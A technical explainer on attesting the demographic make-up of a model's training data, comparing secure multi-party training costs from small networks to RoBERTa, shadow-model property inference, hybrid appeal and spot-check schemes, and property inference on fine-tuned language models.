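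GPUs are less suited to secret shares than to ordinary training. They are built to multiply floating-point numbers quickly, but a 64-bit floating-point number represents whole numbers exactly only up to 2⁵³, and most shares are larger. CrypTen therefore splits each 64-bit share into four 16-bit pieces and multiplies the pieces as floating-point numbers. Of the 16 pairs of pieces, six affect only bits beyond the 64th, which the modulus discards, so ten products are enough.

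*Piranha* (Watson, Wagh and Popa, 2022) is a platform that separates the GPU code from the cryptographic protocol, so the same code can run systems with two, three or four servers. It also uses simpler approximations to save time. According to Jawalkar and colleagues, a large image network reached only 55% accuracy with *Piranha*, compared with 67% in ordinary training. They also object that *Piranha* reveals intermediate values during the softmax, which would violate the confidentiality requirement of an attestation.

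A faster processor does not shorten the wait for messages. Keller and Sun's software trained a digit classifier faster on ordinary processors than a rival system did on GPUs, which they attribute to the large role of communication. The census network would gain little from a GPU, since 300,000 multiplications per step are a small load for any modern processor.

Another option is to compute with less precision, since shorter numbers make messages smaller and comparisons simpler. *QUOTIENT* did this in 2019, using methods engineers had developed for training networks on small embedded devices. With less precision, however, more gradients may round to zero. Keller and Sun aimed for accuracy instead and kept 16 binary digits after the point in their cost estimates. Their digit classifier came within 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy the same network reached in ordinary training.

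Keller and Sun also used an emulator, a program that performs the same calculations with the same precision but without shares. A prover could run one on its own data before the attestation to find out whether secure training is likely to work. It could also use the emulator to train the model it intends to sell. If every operation on shares rounded in a fixed way, the emulator and the servers would produce identical weights, and the verifier could check that the two models are the same by comparing their weights. However, exact rounding takes more communication than random rounding, and with a fixed rule small gradients would round to zero again.

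## Measured costs, from small networks to language models

In 2024, Duddu and colleagues timed the property check and secure training separately, using CrypTen with two semi-honest servers. They averaged 20 runs for each of three tasks. The BONEAGE task checks the share of female patients in the set of hand X-rays. CENSUS-R and CENSUS-S train the same census network, but CENSUS-R checks the share of white people and CENSUS-S checks the share of women.

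| Task (2024) | Time for property check | Time for secure training | Data moved by check | Data moved by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BONEAGE | 1.30 s | 1,367 s | 0.01 GB | 229 GB |
| CENSUS-R | 1.54 s | 1,081 s | 0.01 GB | 874 GB |
| CENSUS-S | 1.68 s | 2,110 s | 0.01 GB | 1,438 GB |

Training took about 700 times as long as the check for CENSUS-R, 1,050 times as long for BONEAGE and 1,260 times as long for CENSUS-S. It also required more than 10,000 times as much communication in every case. Duddu and colleagues left out the citation graph because CrypTen works with the machine-learning library PyTorch, which had no framework for training graph networks on secret shares.

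A secure sum and one comparison need less than a kilobyte of messages, so most of the check's 10 megabytes probably comes from distributing the shares or from software overhead. A more efficient program could send even less data.

Duddu and colleagues concluded that the cryptographic attestation would be hard to use with many provers. A wait of 18 to 35 minutes seems acceptable for one prover with a small network. But a regulator with a thousand provers, each with a case like CENSUS-S, would need 24 days to process them one after another, and the servers would exchange 1.4 petabytes.

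### What the 2024 figures include

These times depend on a fast network. The servers exchanged the 1,438 gigabytes for CENSUS-S in 35 minutes, an average of 5.5 gigabits per second. Sending the same data would take about 3.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 16 hours at 200 megabits per second, not counting the time the servers spend waiting in each round. If the total covers both servers' messages and the connection carries both directions at once, these times would be half as long. Either way, two independent companies in different places may well need hours for a job that took 35 minutes in the experiment.

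The census network moved more data than the X-ray network even though it is smaller, with 56 ReLUs compared with 192 in the layers that Duddu and colleagues trained for the X-rays. Batch size is probably the reason. The census servers processed 64 records per batch instead of up to 8,192, so they needed up to 128 times as many steps to get through the same number of records.

But small batches mainly add rounds. Most of the data the servers send is for processing individual records, such as the ReLU comparisons, so its volume doesn't depend on batch size. The servers resend only the masked weights at every step, and these make up about 2% of the census network's traffic. The number of records is a more likely reason. If traffic is proportional to the number of ReLU comparisons, the census tasks had about 13 and 22 times as many records as the X-ray task. Different record counts would also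 explain why CENSUS-S moved 1.6 times as much data as CENSUS-R with the same network and settings.

The measured traffic is also much higher than the protocol requires. For 32,000 census records and 100 epochs, the necessary messages come to an estimated 54 gigabytes per server, but the two census tasks moved 874 and 1,438 gigabytes. Counting both servers' messages would double the estimate, and the real datasets may have been larger. Software overhead probably explains some of the remaining gap, so better engineering could lower the 2024 figures considerably without any new cryptography.

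The X-ray figures almost certainly leave out most of the network. The servers trained three small layers on top of DenseNet, an existing network that extracts the image features. In its standard form, DenseNet's first layer alone applies a ReLU to 64 grids of 112 by 112 numbers, which takes about 803,000 comparisons per image. At 216 bytes per comparison, a server would send 173 megabytes per image. The whole 229 gigabytes would cover a single pass through that layer for about 1,300 images, and DenseNet has more than a hundred layers. The features must therefore have come from ordinary computation outside the protocol.

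If the prover computes the features itself, the servers cannot verify that the numbers they train on come from X-rays. The servers could instead compute the features on secret shares, and would need to do so only once per image because DenseNet does not change during training. But even for a modest dataset, this would take more communication than the rest of the attestation.

For another part of their work, Duddu and colleagues trained 1,000 ordinary copies of each model, which allows a rough comparison with secure training. On one A100, a data-centre GPU, the copies took 173 minutes for BONEAGE and 50 minutes for the census tasks, or about 10 seconds and 3 seconds per model. Secure training was therefore about 130 times slower for BONEAGE, 360 times for CENSUS-R and 700 times for CENSUS-S. The comparison is only good enough to conclude that secure training was hundreds of times slower, because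 the ordinary models may have had different amounts of training data and a GPU can train several small models at once.

### Image networks trained from scratch

Other researchers have trained larger networks on secret shares, and running times have fallen quickly. A common test is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. According to Jawalkar and colleagues, successive systems cut secure training time on CIFAR-10 from years to months, then weeks, and to about a day by 2022.

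Much of this gain came from moving the work to GPUs. *CryptGPU* (2021), which builds on CrypTen but uses three servers, trained the image network AlexNet 36 times faster than Falcon, an earlier three-server system. In 2022, Watson and colleagues ran two-, three- and four-server protocols on their GPU platform, Piranha, and training was 16 to 48 times faster than with the same protocols on CPUs. They trained a version of VGG, an image network much larger than AlexNet, in a little over a day. *Wildest Dreams* (2024), a review of private training, credits Piranha as the first system to train a network with more than 100 million weights that quickly.

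However, this speed depends on Piranha revealing intermediate values during the softmax. *Spin* (2024) reports that the fully secure softmax in Piranha's published code used such a rough approximation that training failed, with accuracy staying near 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The one-day record was therefore not set by a protocol that would meet the confidentiality requirement.

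Spin took 1,433 seconds per epoch to train a VGG network with a few layers removed on a GPU, or about four hours for ten epochs. It protects the data even when most of the servers are dishonest. Its communication grows in proportion to the number of servers.

Orca, a two-server system from 2024, reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 45 minutes and 69% in 112 minutes, while Piranha had needed a day to reach 55%. Jawalkar and colleagues report that Orca took 26 times less time and 98 times less communication than Piranha. Part of this advantage comes from training networks with thousands of weights instead of millions. On the same large networks, with the same approximations as Piranha, Orca was only about 7.3 times faster. The comparison is still useful to a prover because a small network with accurate arithmetic trained faster and reached higher accuracy than a large one with crude arithmetic.

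The running times for Piranha, Spin and Orca cover only the online phase, which starts when the data arrive, and leave out the work of preparing triples or keys. Leaving it out is reasonable for a service that can prepare them overnight, but a full accounting for an attestation would have to include that work.

Small neural networks still need a lot of bandwidth. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) describes how hospitals could jointly train a small network that classifies blood samples by the cells in them. With three servers, 20 epochs took about 1,200 seconds at 5 gigabits per second and about 2,700 at 1 gigabit per second. If only the transfer time changed, these times imply that the run moved about 230 gigabytes and spent another 825 seconds on everything else. The X-ray task in 2024 moved as much data in five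 times as many epochs, but the two networks and datasets are too different for a closer comparison.

Homomorphic encryption avoids this traffic because one server can train on encrypted data by itself. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a handwritten-digit classifier this way on a GPU. Ten passes over 4,800 images took 2,967 seconds (about 49 minutes). The classifier reached 90.35% accuracy, compared with 90.41% for the same training without encryption. At this rate, one pass over the full dataset's 60,000 training images would take about an hour.

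A single server has no other server to collude with, but someone still has to hold the key that decrypts the result. If the prover holds it, the prover could lie about the result. If the verifier holds it, the verifier could decrypt the training data if the server passed on the encrypted copy. An attestation would therefore still require splitting the key between two parties or proving the result another way.

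### Fine-tuning a language model

Training language models on secret shares takes much more time and communication than training these image networks. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports a baseline for RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with 24 layers and about 355 million weights. Each text was 512 tokens (words or parts of words) long. One iteration of full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight in the model, took about ten minutes and moved 971 gigabytes over a 3-gigabit-per-second network. That is more data than the entire training for CENSUS-R moved.

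The reported running time is not fully reliable. *SecP-Tuning* gives a total of 652 seconds, but its times for the separate stages add up to 792. Both are too short to transfer the stated 971 gigabytes, which would take about 22 minutes even if each server sent half and the network carried both directions at full speed. Either the volume includes more than the traffic between the two servers, or the network was faster than stated.

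The backward pass moved 691 of the 971 gigabytes, so the SecP-Tuning method removes it. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for a good prompt, made of 50 adjustable vectors placed before each text. The data owner proposes 20 prompts at a time. The servers run the model forward on shares for each one, and the data owner uses the results to choose the next 20. The method also replaces the softmax with an approximation built from cosines, which the servers can compute in a single round. With both changes, an iteration moved 57 gigabytes instead of 971.

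This design does not suit an attestation, because the data owner receives the model's outputs, computes the loss and chooses every new prompt. If the data owner is the prover, it could ignore the loss and submit a prompt prepared on different data. The servers would have computed every forward pass correctly, but this would not prove where the final prompt came from. In the 2024 scheme, by contrast, the prover has no influence after it hands over the shares.

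Xie and colleagues keep the whole training step on secret shares, including the backward pass. Their protocol from November 2026, VeilTune, trains an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights are public and stay fixed. Where the model computes hW from an input h and a weight matrix W, the adapted model computes

hW + hAB.

Here A has 1,024 rows and 4 columns, and B has 4 rows and 1,024 columns. Xie and colleagues attached two such pairs to each of the last eight layers of RoBERTa-large, leaving 131,072 weights to train instead of 355 million.

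Training used only 16 examples per class, which makes 32 sentences for SST-2, a task that sorts sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. Each of the 150 training steps used all 32 sentences. The table compares this training with the two methods from *SecP-Tuning* on SST-2 and on AG News, a task that sorts news items by topic. The hours are for networks with a speed of 3 gigabits per second.

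| Method | SST-2 time | SST-2 data | SST-2 accuracy | AG News time | AG News data | AG News accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 65.9 h | 67.4 TB | 85.4% | 75.4 h | 121.3 TB | 86.4% |
| Prompt search in *SecP-Tuning* | 8.8 h | 14.2 TB | 88.1% | 10.4 h | 19.7 TB | 81.3% |
| Adapter by Xie and colleagues | 2.5 h | 3.9 TB | 86.4% | 6.1 h | 10.7 TB | 87.0% |

Xie and colleagues took the first two rows from the earlier work instead of running those methods on their own machines. Full fine-tuning also adjusts about 2,700 times as many weights, so better cryptography accounts for only part of the 17-fold reduction in data on SST-2. But the adapter was slightly more accurate than full fine-tuning on both tasks, so it is a sensible choice for anyone who only needs to adapt a model.

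The secure version was also only slightly less accurate than the same adapter trained in the ordinary way. The gap was 0.3 percentage points on SST-2, 0.6 on AG News, 1.5 on RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and 1.7 on Yelp (rating restaurant and shop reviews as positive or negative).

Xie and colleagues tested a method that avoids the backward pass by estimating the direction of improvement from two forward passes. For this adapter, it took 929 steps to come within one point of its final accuracy, while Adam took 58. Each step also moved more data, so the method would have needed about 24 times as much communication as Adam.

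### Where the traffic comes from

VeilTune relies on three techniques. The first, token packing, avoids computing on padding. Ordinary software pads all texts in a batch to the length of the longest one, which adds little overhead on a GPU but a lot on secret shares. Xie and colleagues instead join the real tokens of all texts into one sequence. In the last layer, they compute the full result only at the one position per text that is used for the model's answer. Packing reduces the data moved per step from 42.0 to 22.6 gigabytes, excluding the weight update. Packing also requires the servers to know the length of every text. In an attestation, this would leak a little information about the training data. The prover could prevent the leak by padding all texts to a fixed length, but that would add overhead.

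The second technique is a set of approximations designed for the extreme values that occur in training. Each one computes its function accurately on a small interval, and either maps other inputs into that interval or applies a simple formula to them. For example, RoBERTa uses GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. The two are almost equal for inputs above 4 or below −4, so the servers use the ReLU there and a polynomial in between. Compared with CrypTen's standard approximations, this set saves 6 gigabytes and 457 rounds per step. More importantly, the standard approximations produced a gradient too inaccurate to train with.

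The third technique discards training steps that a truncation failure has spoiled, without either server learning which steps these are. Normal gradient entries are around 1 or smaller, while a failure typically produces entries around ten million. The servers compare every entry with 10 and compute a secret bit o, which is 1 if all entries are within the limit and 0 otherwise. They then set each weight to

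old weight + o · (updated weight − old weight).

The weight changes as usual if o is 1 and keeps its old value if o is 0. The limit can be approximate because, of 1,650 steps across all four tasks, the largest entry was below 1 in 1,037, above a million in 532, and in between in only 81.

Together, the techniques that reduce communication cut the data moved in a step by a factor of 2.4. The table shows the figures for one SST-2 step with all these techniques in use. The slow network has a bandwidth of 200 megabits per second and a round-trip delay of 40 milliseconds.

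| Stage | Fast network | Slow network | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix products, forward | 4.9 s | 35 s | 0.7 GB |
| Softmax | 8.4 s | 100 s | 3.1 GB |
| GELU | 26.5 s | 322 s | 15.3 GB |
| Layer normalisation | 3.8 s | 40 s | 0.6 GB |
| Loss | 0.1 s | 2 s | under 0.1 GB |
| Backward pass | 9.5 s | 90 s | 2.9 GB |
| Adam and step skipping | 6.3 s | 76 s | 3.3 GB |
| Total | 59.6 s | 664 s | 25.9 GB |

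GELU accounts for 59% of the data transferred. The matrix products need very little because the model's own weights are public. The backward pass moves about a seventh as much data as the forward pass, whereas in full fine-tuning it moved 2.7 times as much. VeilTune saves the values it needs from the forward pass and doesn't need to compute gradients for the 355 million fixed weights. Preparing the triples adds 6.8 gigabytes per step, or about 1 terabyte over the whole run.

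The SST-2 run took 2.5 hours on the fast network and 27.7 hours on the slow one. Training on the Yelp reviews, which average 100 tokens instead of 17, took 11.8 hours on the fast network and 126 hours on the slow one. Both runs used only 32 texts. One pass over 10,000 sentences as short as those in SST-2 would take a little over five hours on the fast network and transfer about 8 terabytes, so secure tuning on a modest dataset is possible for a company willing to spend a day or two on it.

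Xie and colleagues designed VeilTune for a data owner and a model owner who do not trust each other. The data owner runs the first 16 layers without secret sharing and secret-shares only the results. In an attestation, a dishonest prover could share results that do not come from its texts, just as it could invent the X-ray features. To prevent this, the servers would need to compute those layers on secret shares, but only once for each text because the layers never change. For the 32 sentences, this would take roughly 45 gigabytes, about 1% of the run. The attestation would then cover the data used for the adapter, but not the much larger collection of text on which RoBERTa was originally trained.

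### Scaling up to a full language model

Whether secure training could cover that original collection depends on the cost per token. An SST-2 step moves 25.9 gigabytes for 32 sentences with an average of 17 tokens, or about 544 tokens. That is

25.9 GB / 544 ≈ 48 MB per token.

The other three tasks come to between 40 and 52 megabytes per token, so the rate hardly depends on the length of the texts in this range. Now suppose that a developer wants to train on 15 trillion tokens, a realistic number for a large language model in 2024. At the same rate, the servers would exchange

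48 × 10⁶ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 7 × 10²⁰ bytes.

This total must include both directions, because the slow network could carry at most 16.6 gigabytes one way during a 664-second step. A connection carrying 1 terabit per second in each direction would still be busy for about 90 years.

The calculation is only an illustration, and it omits several things that would raise the figure. A large language model has many more layers than the eight VeilTune trains, and each layer is much wider. All its weights would be secret, so the matrix products would no longer be negligible. The model would have to predict a token from a vocabulary of many thousands at every position, rather than choose among a few answers at one position per text. The softmax computation grows with the square of the text length, and texts in large-scale training run to thousands of tokens. Adam and step skipping together transfer about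 25 kilobytes per trained weight at every step, or 25 terabytes for every billion weights. The estimate also excludes preparing triples and any protection against malicious servers.

Other simplifications raise the estimate. In large-scale training, each weight update covers millions of tokens instead of 544, so it may account for a smaller share of the bytes per token. A developer could also choose a network that suits secret sharing, such as one with ReLUs instead of GELUs. On balance, 7 × 10²⁰ bytes is probably far too low for a model of current size.

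### Could better protocols close the gap?

Between 2017 and 2024, the time needed for secure training on CIFAR-10 fell from years to less than two hours, a speedup of roughly 10,000 times. If the next decade brought a similar speedup, which is an optimistic assumption, secure training of language models would take far less time.

But part of that gain cannot be repeated, because it came from replacing ordinary processors with GPUs, switching to smaller networks and shifting work to a dealer whose time is not counted. Reductions in communication on the same task have been smaller. In 2025, You and colleagues fine-tuned with 4.08 times less communication than an earlier secret-sharing protocol at the same accuracy, and about 20 times less when they accepted an accuracy loss of up to one percentage point. VeilTune's techniques gave a comparable saving of 2.4-fold per step.

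The gain needed is much larger. If the two servers had a connection of 100 gigabits per second in each direction and 100 days for training, they could exchange about 2 × 10¹⁷ bytes. Communication would have to fall by a factor of about 3,300, even if each token required only as much as it does for RoBERTa. A model with 100 layers, each 16 times as wide as VeilTune's eight, would need about 200 times as much communication per token, which would raise the necessary reduction to a factor of more than 600,000.

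There is also a limit to what better protocols of this kind can achieve. VeilTune sends nearly a kilobyte for each GELU. The best methods based on function secret sharing open a single masked number per GELU, which takes 8 bytes in each direction with 64-bit numbers. A protocol that sent nothing else would send about 60 times less data than VeilTune for each GELU, or about 240 times less with 16-bit numbers. That is still short of the factor of 3,300, and the dealer would have to supply large keys for every operation. Going further would require networks with far fewer nonlinear operations, or a kind of cryptography in which the servers do not have to exchange a message for each one.

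Instead of relying on a 3,300-fold better protocol, the servers could divide each batch among many pairs of machines, connected by a few thousand links of 100 gigabits per second. A very large company might be able to build this for a model the size of RoBERTa. For a model that needs a 600,000-fold gain, it is hard to imagine anyone paying for that many links between two independent operators just to prove what was in the training data.

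The property check has no comparable problem with scale. To test one attribute bit for each of a billion documents, each server sends 24 gigabytes, which takes about three minutes at 1 gigabit per second.

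## Using the cryptographic check only when a cheaper test is not enough

Secure training is the slow part of the 2024 scheme, so Duddu and colleagues try to let most provers skip it. In their hybrid attestation, the verifier first tries to infer what was in the training data from the model's weights, which requires no servers or secret shares. Provers go through the cryptographic protocol only if they or the verifier have reason to doubt the result.

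### Guessing the proportion from the weights

The first stage, inference-based attestation, puts the property inference attack to legitimate use. For the X-ray model, it has four steps.

1. The verifier takes its own collection of hand X-rays and draws many datasets from it, some with 20% female patients, some with 30%, and so on up to 80%.
2. It trains a model like the prover's on each dataset. These are the shadow models.
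3. It trains a second network, the attestation classifier, to tell from a shadow model's first-layer weights whether its data had the required share of female patients.
4. It runs the classifier on the first-layer weights of the prover's model and passes the prover if the score is above a threshold.

Weights are hard to use as input because the units in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the network's predictions. The standard classifier for this purpose, as *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) describes it, gives the same answer whatever order the units are in.

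Duddu and colleagues tested the method on four properties: the proportion of female patients in the X-rays, the proportions of women and of white people in the census data, and the mean number of links in the citation graph. The classifier often failed to identify the exact value, so they let it accept neighbouring values too. A pass for a required proportion of 0.5 therefore means the true proportion could be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, whereas the property check on secret shares can distinguish 499 women in a thousand from 500.

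The wider target helped, but some cases stayed hard. One measure of a classifier is the chance that it scores a random compliant model above a random non-compliant one, which is 50% for guessing. For X-rays with a required share of 0.6, the wider target raised this chance from 68% to 87%. For women in the census data with a required share of 0.5, it rose only from 55% to 65%.

On one A100 GPU, training 1,000 shadow models and ten classifiers took 373 minutes for the X-rays, 135 for the citation graph and 56 for the census tasks. Duddu and colleagues consider this reasonable because it is done only once, but a single secure training run took only 23 minutes for the X-rays and 18 or 35 for the census tasks. The preparation therefore saves time only if many provers use the same kind of model. A verifier who meets a new architecture with every prover would finish sooner by using the cryptographic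 protocol from the start.

### How often the classifier is right

The threshold determines which errors the verifier makes. The table shows how many compliant provers pass when the threshold lets 5% of non-compliant provers pass, both for the original classifier and for a version that Duddu and colleagues hardened against cheating.

| Task | Required value | Compliant provers passed, original | Compliant provers passed, hardened |
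|---|---|---|---|
| Citation graph, mean links | 11 | 24% | 20% |
| Citation graph, mean links | 17 | 100% | 100% |
| X-rays, female patients | 0.3 | 99% | 99% |
| X-rays, female patients | 0.5 | 53% | 43% |
| Census, women | 0 or 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Census, women | 0.2 | 70% | 57% |
| Census, women | 0.5 | 13% | 14% |
| Census, white people | 0.1 | 21% | 6% |
| Census, white people | 0.5 | 10% | 12% |

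The classifier is nearly perfect at the extremes but poor in the middle. Passing 5% of all provers at random would pass 5% of the compliant ones, so passing 13% of them is not much better than ignoring the model.

One reason may be purely statistical. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, found that in some settings a classifier of this kind reveals about as much as looking at a few dozen training records. Someone who sees 30 random records can estimate a share p with a standard error of

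√(p(1 − p) / 30),

which is 9 percentage points at p = 0.5, 5 at p = 0.1 and zero at p = 0 or 1. With an error of 9 points, it is hard to tell 0.6 from 0.7.

The census network's perfect scores at 0 and 1 may have another cause. If its data contain no women and it has a separate input for "female", that input is always zero, so its first-layer weights get zero gradient and learn nothing from the data. This should be easy to spot.

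A low pass rate among compliant provers also makes a pass less convincing. Suppose 1,000 provers take the census test with a required share of 0.5, and half of them are compliant. The hardened classifier passes 70 of the 500 compliant provers (14%) and 25 of the 500 others (5%). More than a quarter of the provers that pass should therefore have failed, even though the false acceptance rate is only 5%.

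### Provers who try to deceive the classifier

A dishonest prover could deceive the original classifier by altering its model slightly, with little loss of accuracy. Duddu and colleagues made the classifier harder to deceive by adding altered models to its training data. The table gives the false acceptance rates for altered models.

| Task | Required value | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
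| Citation graph, mean links | 9 to 17 | 100% | 0% |
| X-rays, female patients | 0.2 to 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Census, white people | 0.4 | 82% | 5% |
| Census, white people | 0.6 | 31% | 31% |
| Census, women | 0.4 | 34% | 29% |
| Census, women | 0.6 | 19% | 14% |

Duddu and colleagues' conclusion that hardening makes the method robust holds for the X-rays and the citation graph, but in three of the four census rows a dishonest prover still has a 14% to 31% chance of passing. A verifier who sets the threshold for 5% false acceptances on honest models would therefore accept several times as many dishonest provers as planned. The tests also cover only one type of alteration, and a prover could look for another.

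### Letting rejected provers appeal

The hybrid has two modes. In the first, the verifier fixes the initial test's false acceptance rate at 5%, accepts provers that pass, and lets rejected provers appeal to the cryptographic protocol. A compliant prover always wins its appeal, so the false rejection rate falls to zero. The false acceptance rate stays at 5% because the cryptographic protocol doesn't check provers that pass the initial test.

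The saving depends on how many compliant provers need to appeal. For women in the census data at 0.5, the hardened classifier passes 14%, so 86% have to appeal. Secure training for this task took 2,110 seconds, and the average time per compliant prover is

0.86 × 2,110 s ≈ 1,815 s.

The table does the same for other cases, with the 2024 times and data volumes.

| Task | Required share | Compliant provers who must appeal | Average time | Average data |
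|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, female patients | 0.3 | 1% | 14 s | 2 GB |
| X-rays, female patients | 0.5 | 57% | 779 s | 130 GB |
| Census, women | 0.2 | 43% | 907 s | 619 GB |
| Census, women | 0.5 | 86% | 1,815 s | 1,237 GB |
| Census, white people | 0.5 | 88% | 951 s | 769 GB |
| Census, white people | 0.8 | 34% | 368 s | 297 GB |

The saving is nearly 100% for X-rays at 0.3 but only 14% for women in the census data at 0.5. The small saving at 0.5 is unfortunate because women make up about half of most populations, so a rule on representativeness would probably set its target near there. For the census task, a thousand compliant provers would occupy the servers for 21 days instead of 24.

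These averages assume that non-compliant provers never appeal. Duddu and colleagues argue that a rational prover with non-compliant data would not, since it would only fail again. But their own cost formula includes every rejected prover, which gives a safer estimate. A prover loses little by appealing unless the verifier charges for it, and one that has relabelled its records might well appeal in the hope of passing the property check, which uses only the labels.

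After a successful appeal, the verifier approves only the new model that the servers trained, not the prover's original model, which the classifier examined.

### Spot-checking accepted provers

In the second mode, the verifier fixes the false rejection rate at 5% and does not allow appeals. It then runs the cryptographic protocol with a random sample of the accepted provers.

Suppose the classifier has accepted 100 provers, 10 of them wrongly, and the verifier checks 30. The probability of finding exactly t of the 10 is

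C(10, t) · C(90, 30 − t) / C(100, 30),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without putting anything back. The most likely result is t = 3, with a probability of 28%. The chance of finding none is about 2%, so the verifier finds at least one with a probability of about 98%.

The 30 checks can find some wrongly accepted provers and still miss others. Duddu and colleagues subtract the number the checks are most likely to find from the total number of false acceptances, which leaves seven among the 70 unchecked provers. There is a 37% chance that the checks find two or fewer, which would leave more than seven. For the task involving women in the census data, the 30 checks take 17.6 hours and transfer 43 terabytes.

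Random checks remove false acceptances only in proportion to the share of accepted provers checked, so checking 30% of them removes 30% of the errors on average. This works well if the classifier is already good. For X-rays with a required share of 0.4, the hardened classifier catches 87% of non-compliant provers at a 5% false rejection rate. Given 100 compliant and 100 non-compliant provers, it accepts 95 of the compliant ones and 13 of the non-compliant ones, so about 12% of acceptances are wrong, close to the example.

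For women in the census data at 0.5, the test catches only 18% of non-compliant provers. It accepts 95 compliant and 82 non-compliant provers, so 46% of acceptances are wrong. To lower the false acceptance rate from 82% to the first mode's 5%, the verifier would have to check about 94% of the accepted provers (166 of 177). The first mode reaches 5% with 86 appeals if only compliant provers appeal, and it permanently rejects no compliant prover. The second mode would reject five compliant provers and give them no way to appeal.

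Planning the number of checks is also harder in practice than in the example. The verifier can count false acceptances among its own test models, but the number among real applicants depends on how many of them break the rule, and the verifier does not know that.

Spot-checks could do more good by deterring cheats than by catching them, but Duddu and colleagues do not model this. Let G be what a non-compliant prover gains from a false approval and F the penalty if a check exposes it. With a 30% chance of a check, an accepted prover gains on average

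0.7 · G − 0.3 · F,

which is negative only if the penalty is more than 2.3 times the gain. With a 10% chance, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain. A regulator that can impose heavy fines could therefore get by with few checks. A customer buying a model can usually do no more than refuse to buy it, and would need many.

The verifier could also check the provers with the lowest passing scores instead of choosing at random. This should catch more honest mistakes, but a prover who has altered its model to get a high score would be the last to be checked.

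### What the verifier has to have

Inference-based attestation requires data as well as computing power. Duddu and colleagues assume that the verifier's records come from the same distribution as the prover's. A regulator would need enough hand X-rays of its own, with the patients' sex recorded, to build datasets ranging from 20% to 80% female patients. Even then, X-rays from other hospitals may differ in the patients' ages or the make of the machine. The weights would reflect those differences too, and the classifier could mistake them for a difference in the share of female patients.

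The verifier also needs the weights and needs to know in detail how the prover trained the model. Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *Dissecting Distribution Inference* that the accuracy of such inferences varied widely once they relaxed the assumptions about the model's architecture and feature extractor. A cooperative prover can disclose both, so this matters less for attestation than for an attack. But a prover who gives false details could make the classifier unreliable.

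Protecting individual patients with differential privacy need not weaken the test. Duddu and colleagues cite evidence that inference works better on models trained this way, as long as the verifier knows the privacy settings. The simplest defence against inference is to resample the training data so that the sensitive share matches some other value. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* found this effective in most cases, but a prover who resamples its data to the required share has complied with the rule.

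### Inferring the make-up of a language model's data

Some larger models reveal the make-up of their data more accurately than the census network does. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with about seven or eight billion weights on 6,500 medical conversations. The patient was a woman in 30%, 50% or 70% of the conversations. They then tried to infer that percentage without looking at the weights.

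The first method gives the model an opening line from a patient, has it write thousands of conversations, and counts how many of the invented patients are women. The second uses 35 to 42 shadow models instead of 1,000 and predicts the share of women from how often words such as "his" and "female" occur in a model's text. The table gives the average errors for Llama 3, in percentage points.

| Method | Fine-tuning on | 30% women | 50% women | 70% women |
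|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting invented patients | whole conversations | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Counting invented patients | doctors' answers only | 23.6 | 5.8 | 14.0 |
| Word frequencies | whole conversations | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Word frequencies | doctors' answers only | 8.3 | 7.3 | 10.7 |

If the model learned to produce whole conversations, the estimate is good even at 50%, where the 2024 classifier was weakest. If it learned to produce only the doctors' answers, its training did less to make it memorise who the patients were. The patients it invents then partly reflect the original Llama 3, whose invented patients are 63% women. If that explains the 23.6-point error, a dataset with 30% women would look like one with 54%, and would pass a rule that requires about half.

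Knowing the original model matters here too. When Huang and colleagues trained the shadow models from Llama 3 but tested a model built on Llama 1, the word-frequency error for answers-only training rose from about 7 to 20 points at both 30% and 70% women. The mismatch made little difference for models trained on whole conversations.

Safety training before fine-tuning may also distort the estimate. Conversations about childbirth made up 10.6% of another version of the data, and estimating that share by counting them in text generated by Llama 3 gave errors of 4.6 to 7.7 percentage points. Huang and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training had taught the model to avoid the subject. Such avoidance could make an honest prover fail a test.

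A dishonest prover could deliberately distort the estimate after fine-tuning. To protect confidential data, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, gave fine-tuned models further training so that about half of the patients they invented were women, whatever the share in the data. For models trained on whole conversations, the average error of the counting method rose from 3.5 points to between 13.6 and 17.4. Always guessing 50% gives an error of about 13 points. The quality of the medical answers hardly changed. The word-frequency method's error rose less, from 3 points to between 7 and 8.

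A company could use this defence to cheat in an attestation by fine-tuning a model on data that is 30% women, then adjusting the model until a verifier's count comes out near 50%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could hide demographic bias in training data. A verifier could try to harden its test with adjusted models, as in the 2024 work, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

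Other methods try to infer what went into pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) estimates the shares of different domains, such as computer code, from a model's responses to neutral prompts. It allows for a model that writes code more or less often than code appears in its training data, but assumes that the code it writes resembles the code in that data. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes a method that uses the tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model reads, to infer the mix of text used to build it. That mix may differ from the one used to train the model. Both methods estimate the mix of broad categories of text and do not show how well the data represent women or any other group.

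With models of this size, the verifier has no practical way to check an estimate it doubts. The hybrid reduces how often the verifier needs secure training, but an appeal or a spot-check still requires it, and each run takes as long as before. On two servers, even a small adapter for RoBERTa-large, a model about 20 times smaller than Llama 3, took 2.5 hours to train on 32 sentences.

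## Other ways to tie a model to its data: commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware

The two servers check the data in less than two seconds. Nearly all the remaining work is retraining the model under secure multi-party computation, so that the verifier knows which data produced it. A more efficient way to link the model to the checked data would make this retraining unnecessary. The trainer could publish a commitment, which is a fingerprint of its data, give a zero-knowledge proof that it trained on that data, or train on trusted hardware that signs a record of the training.

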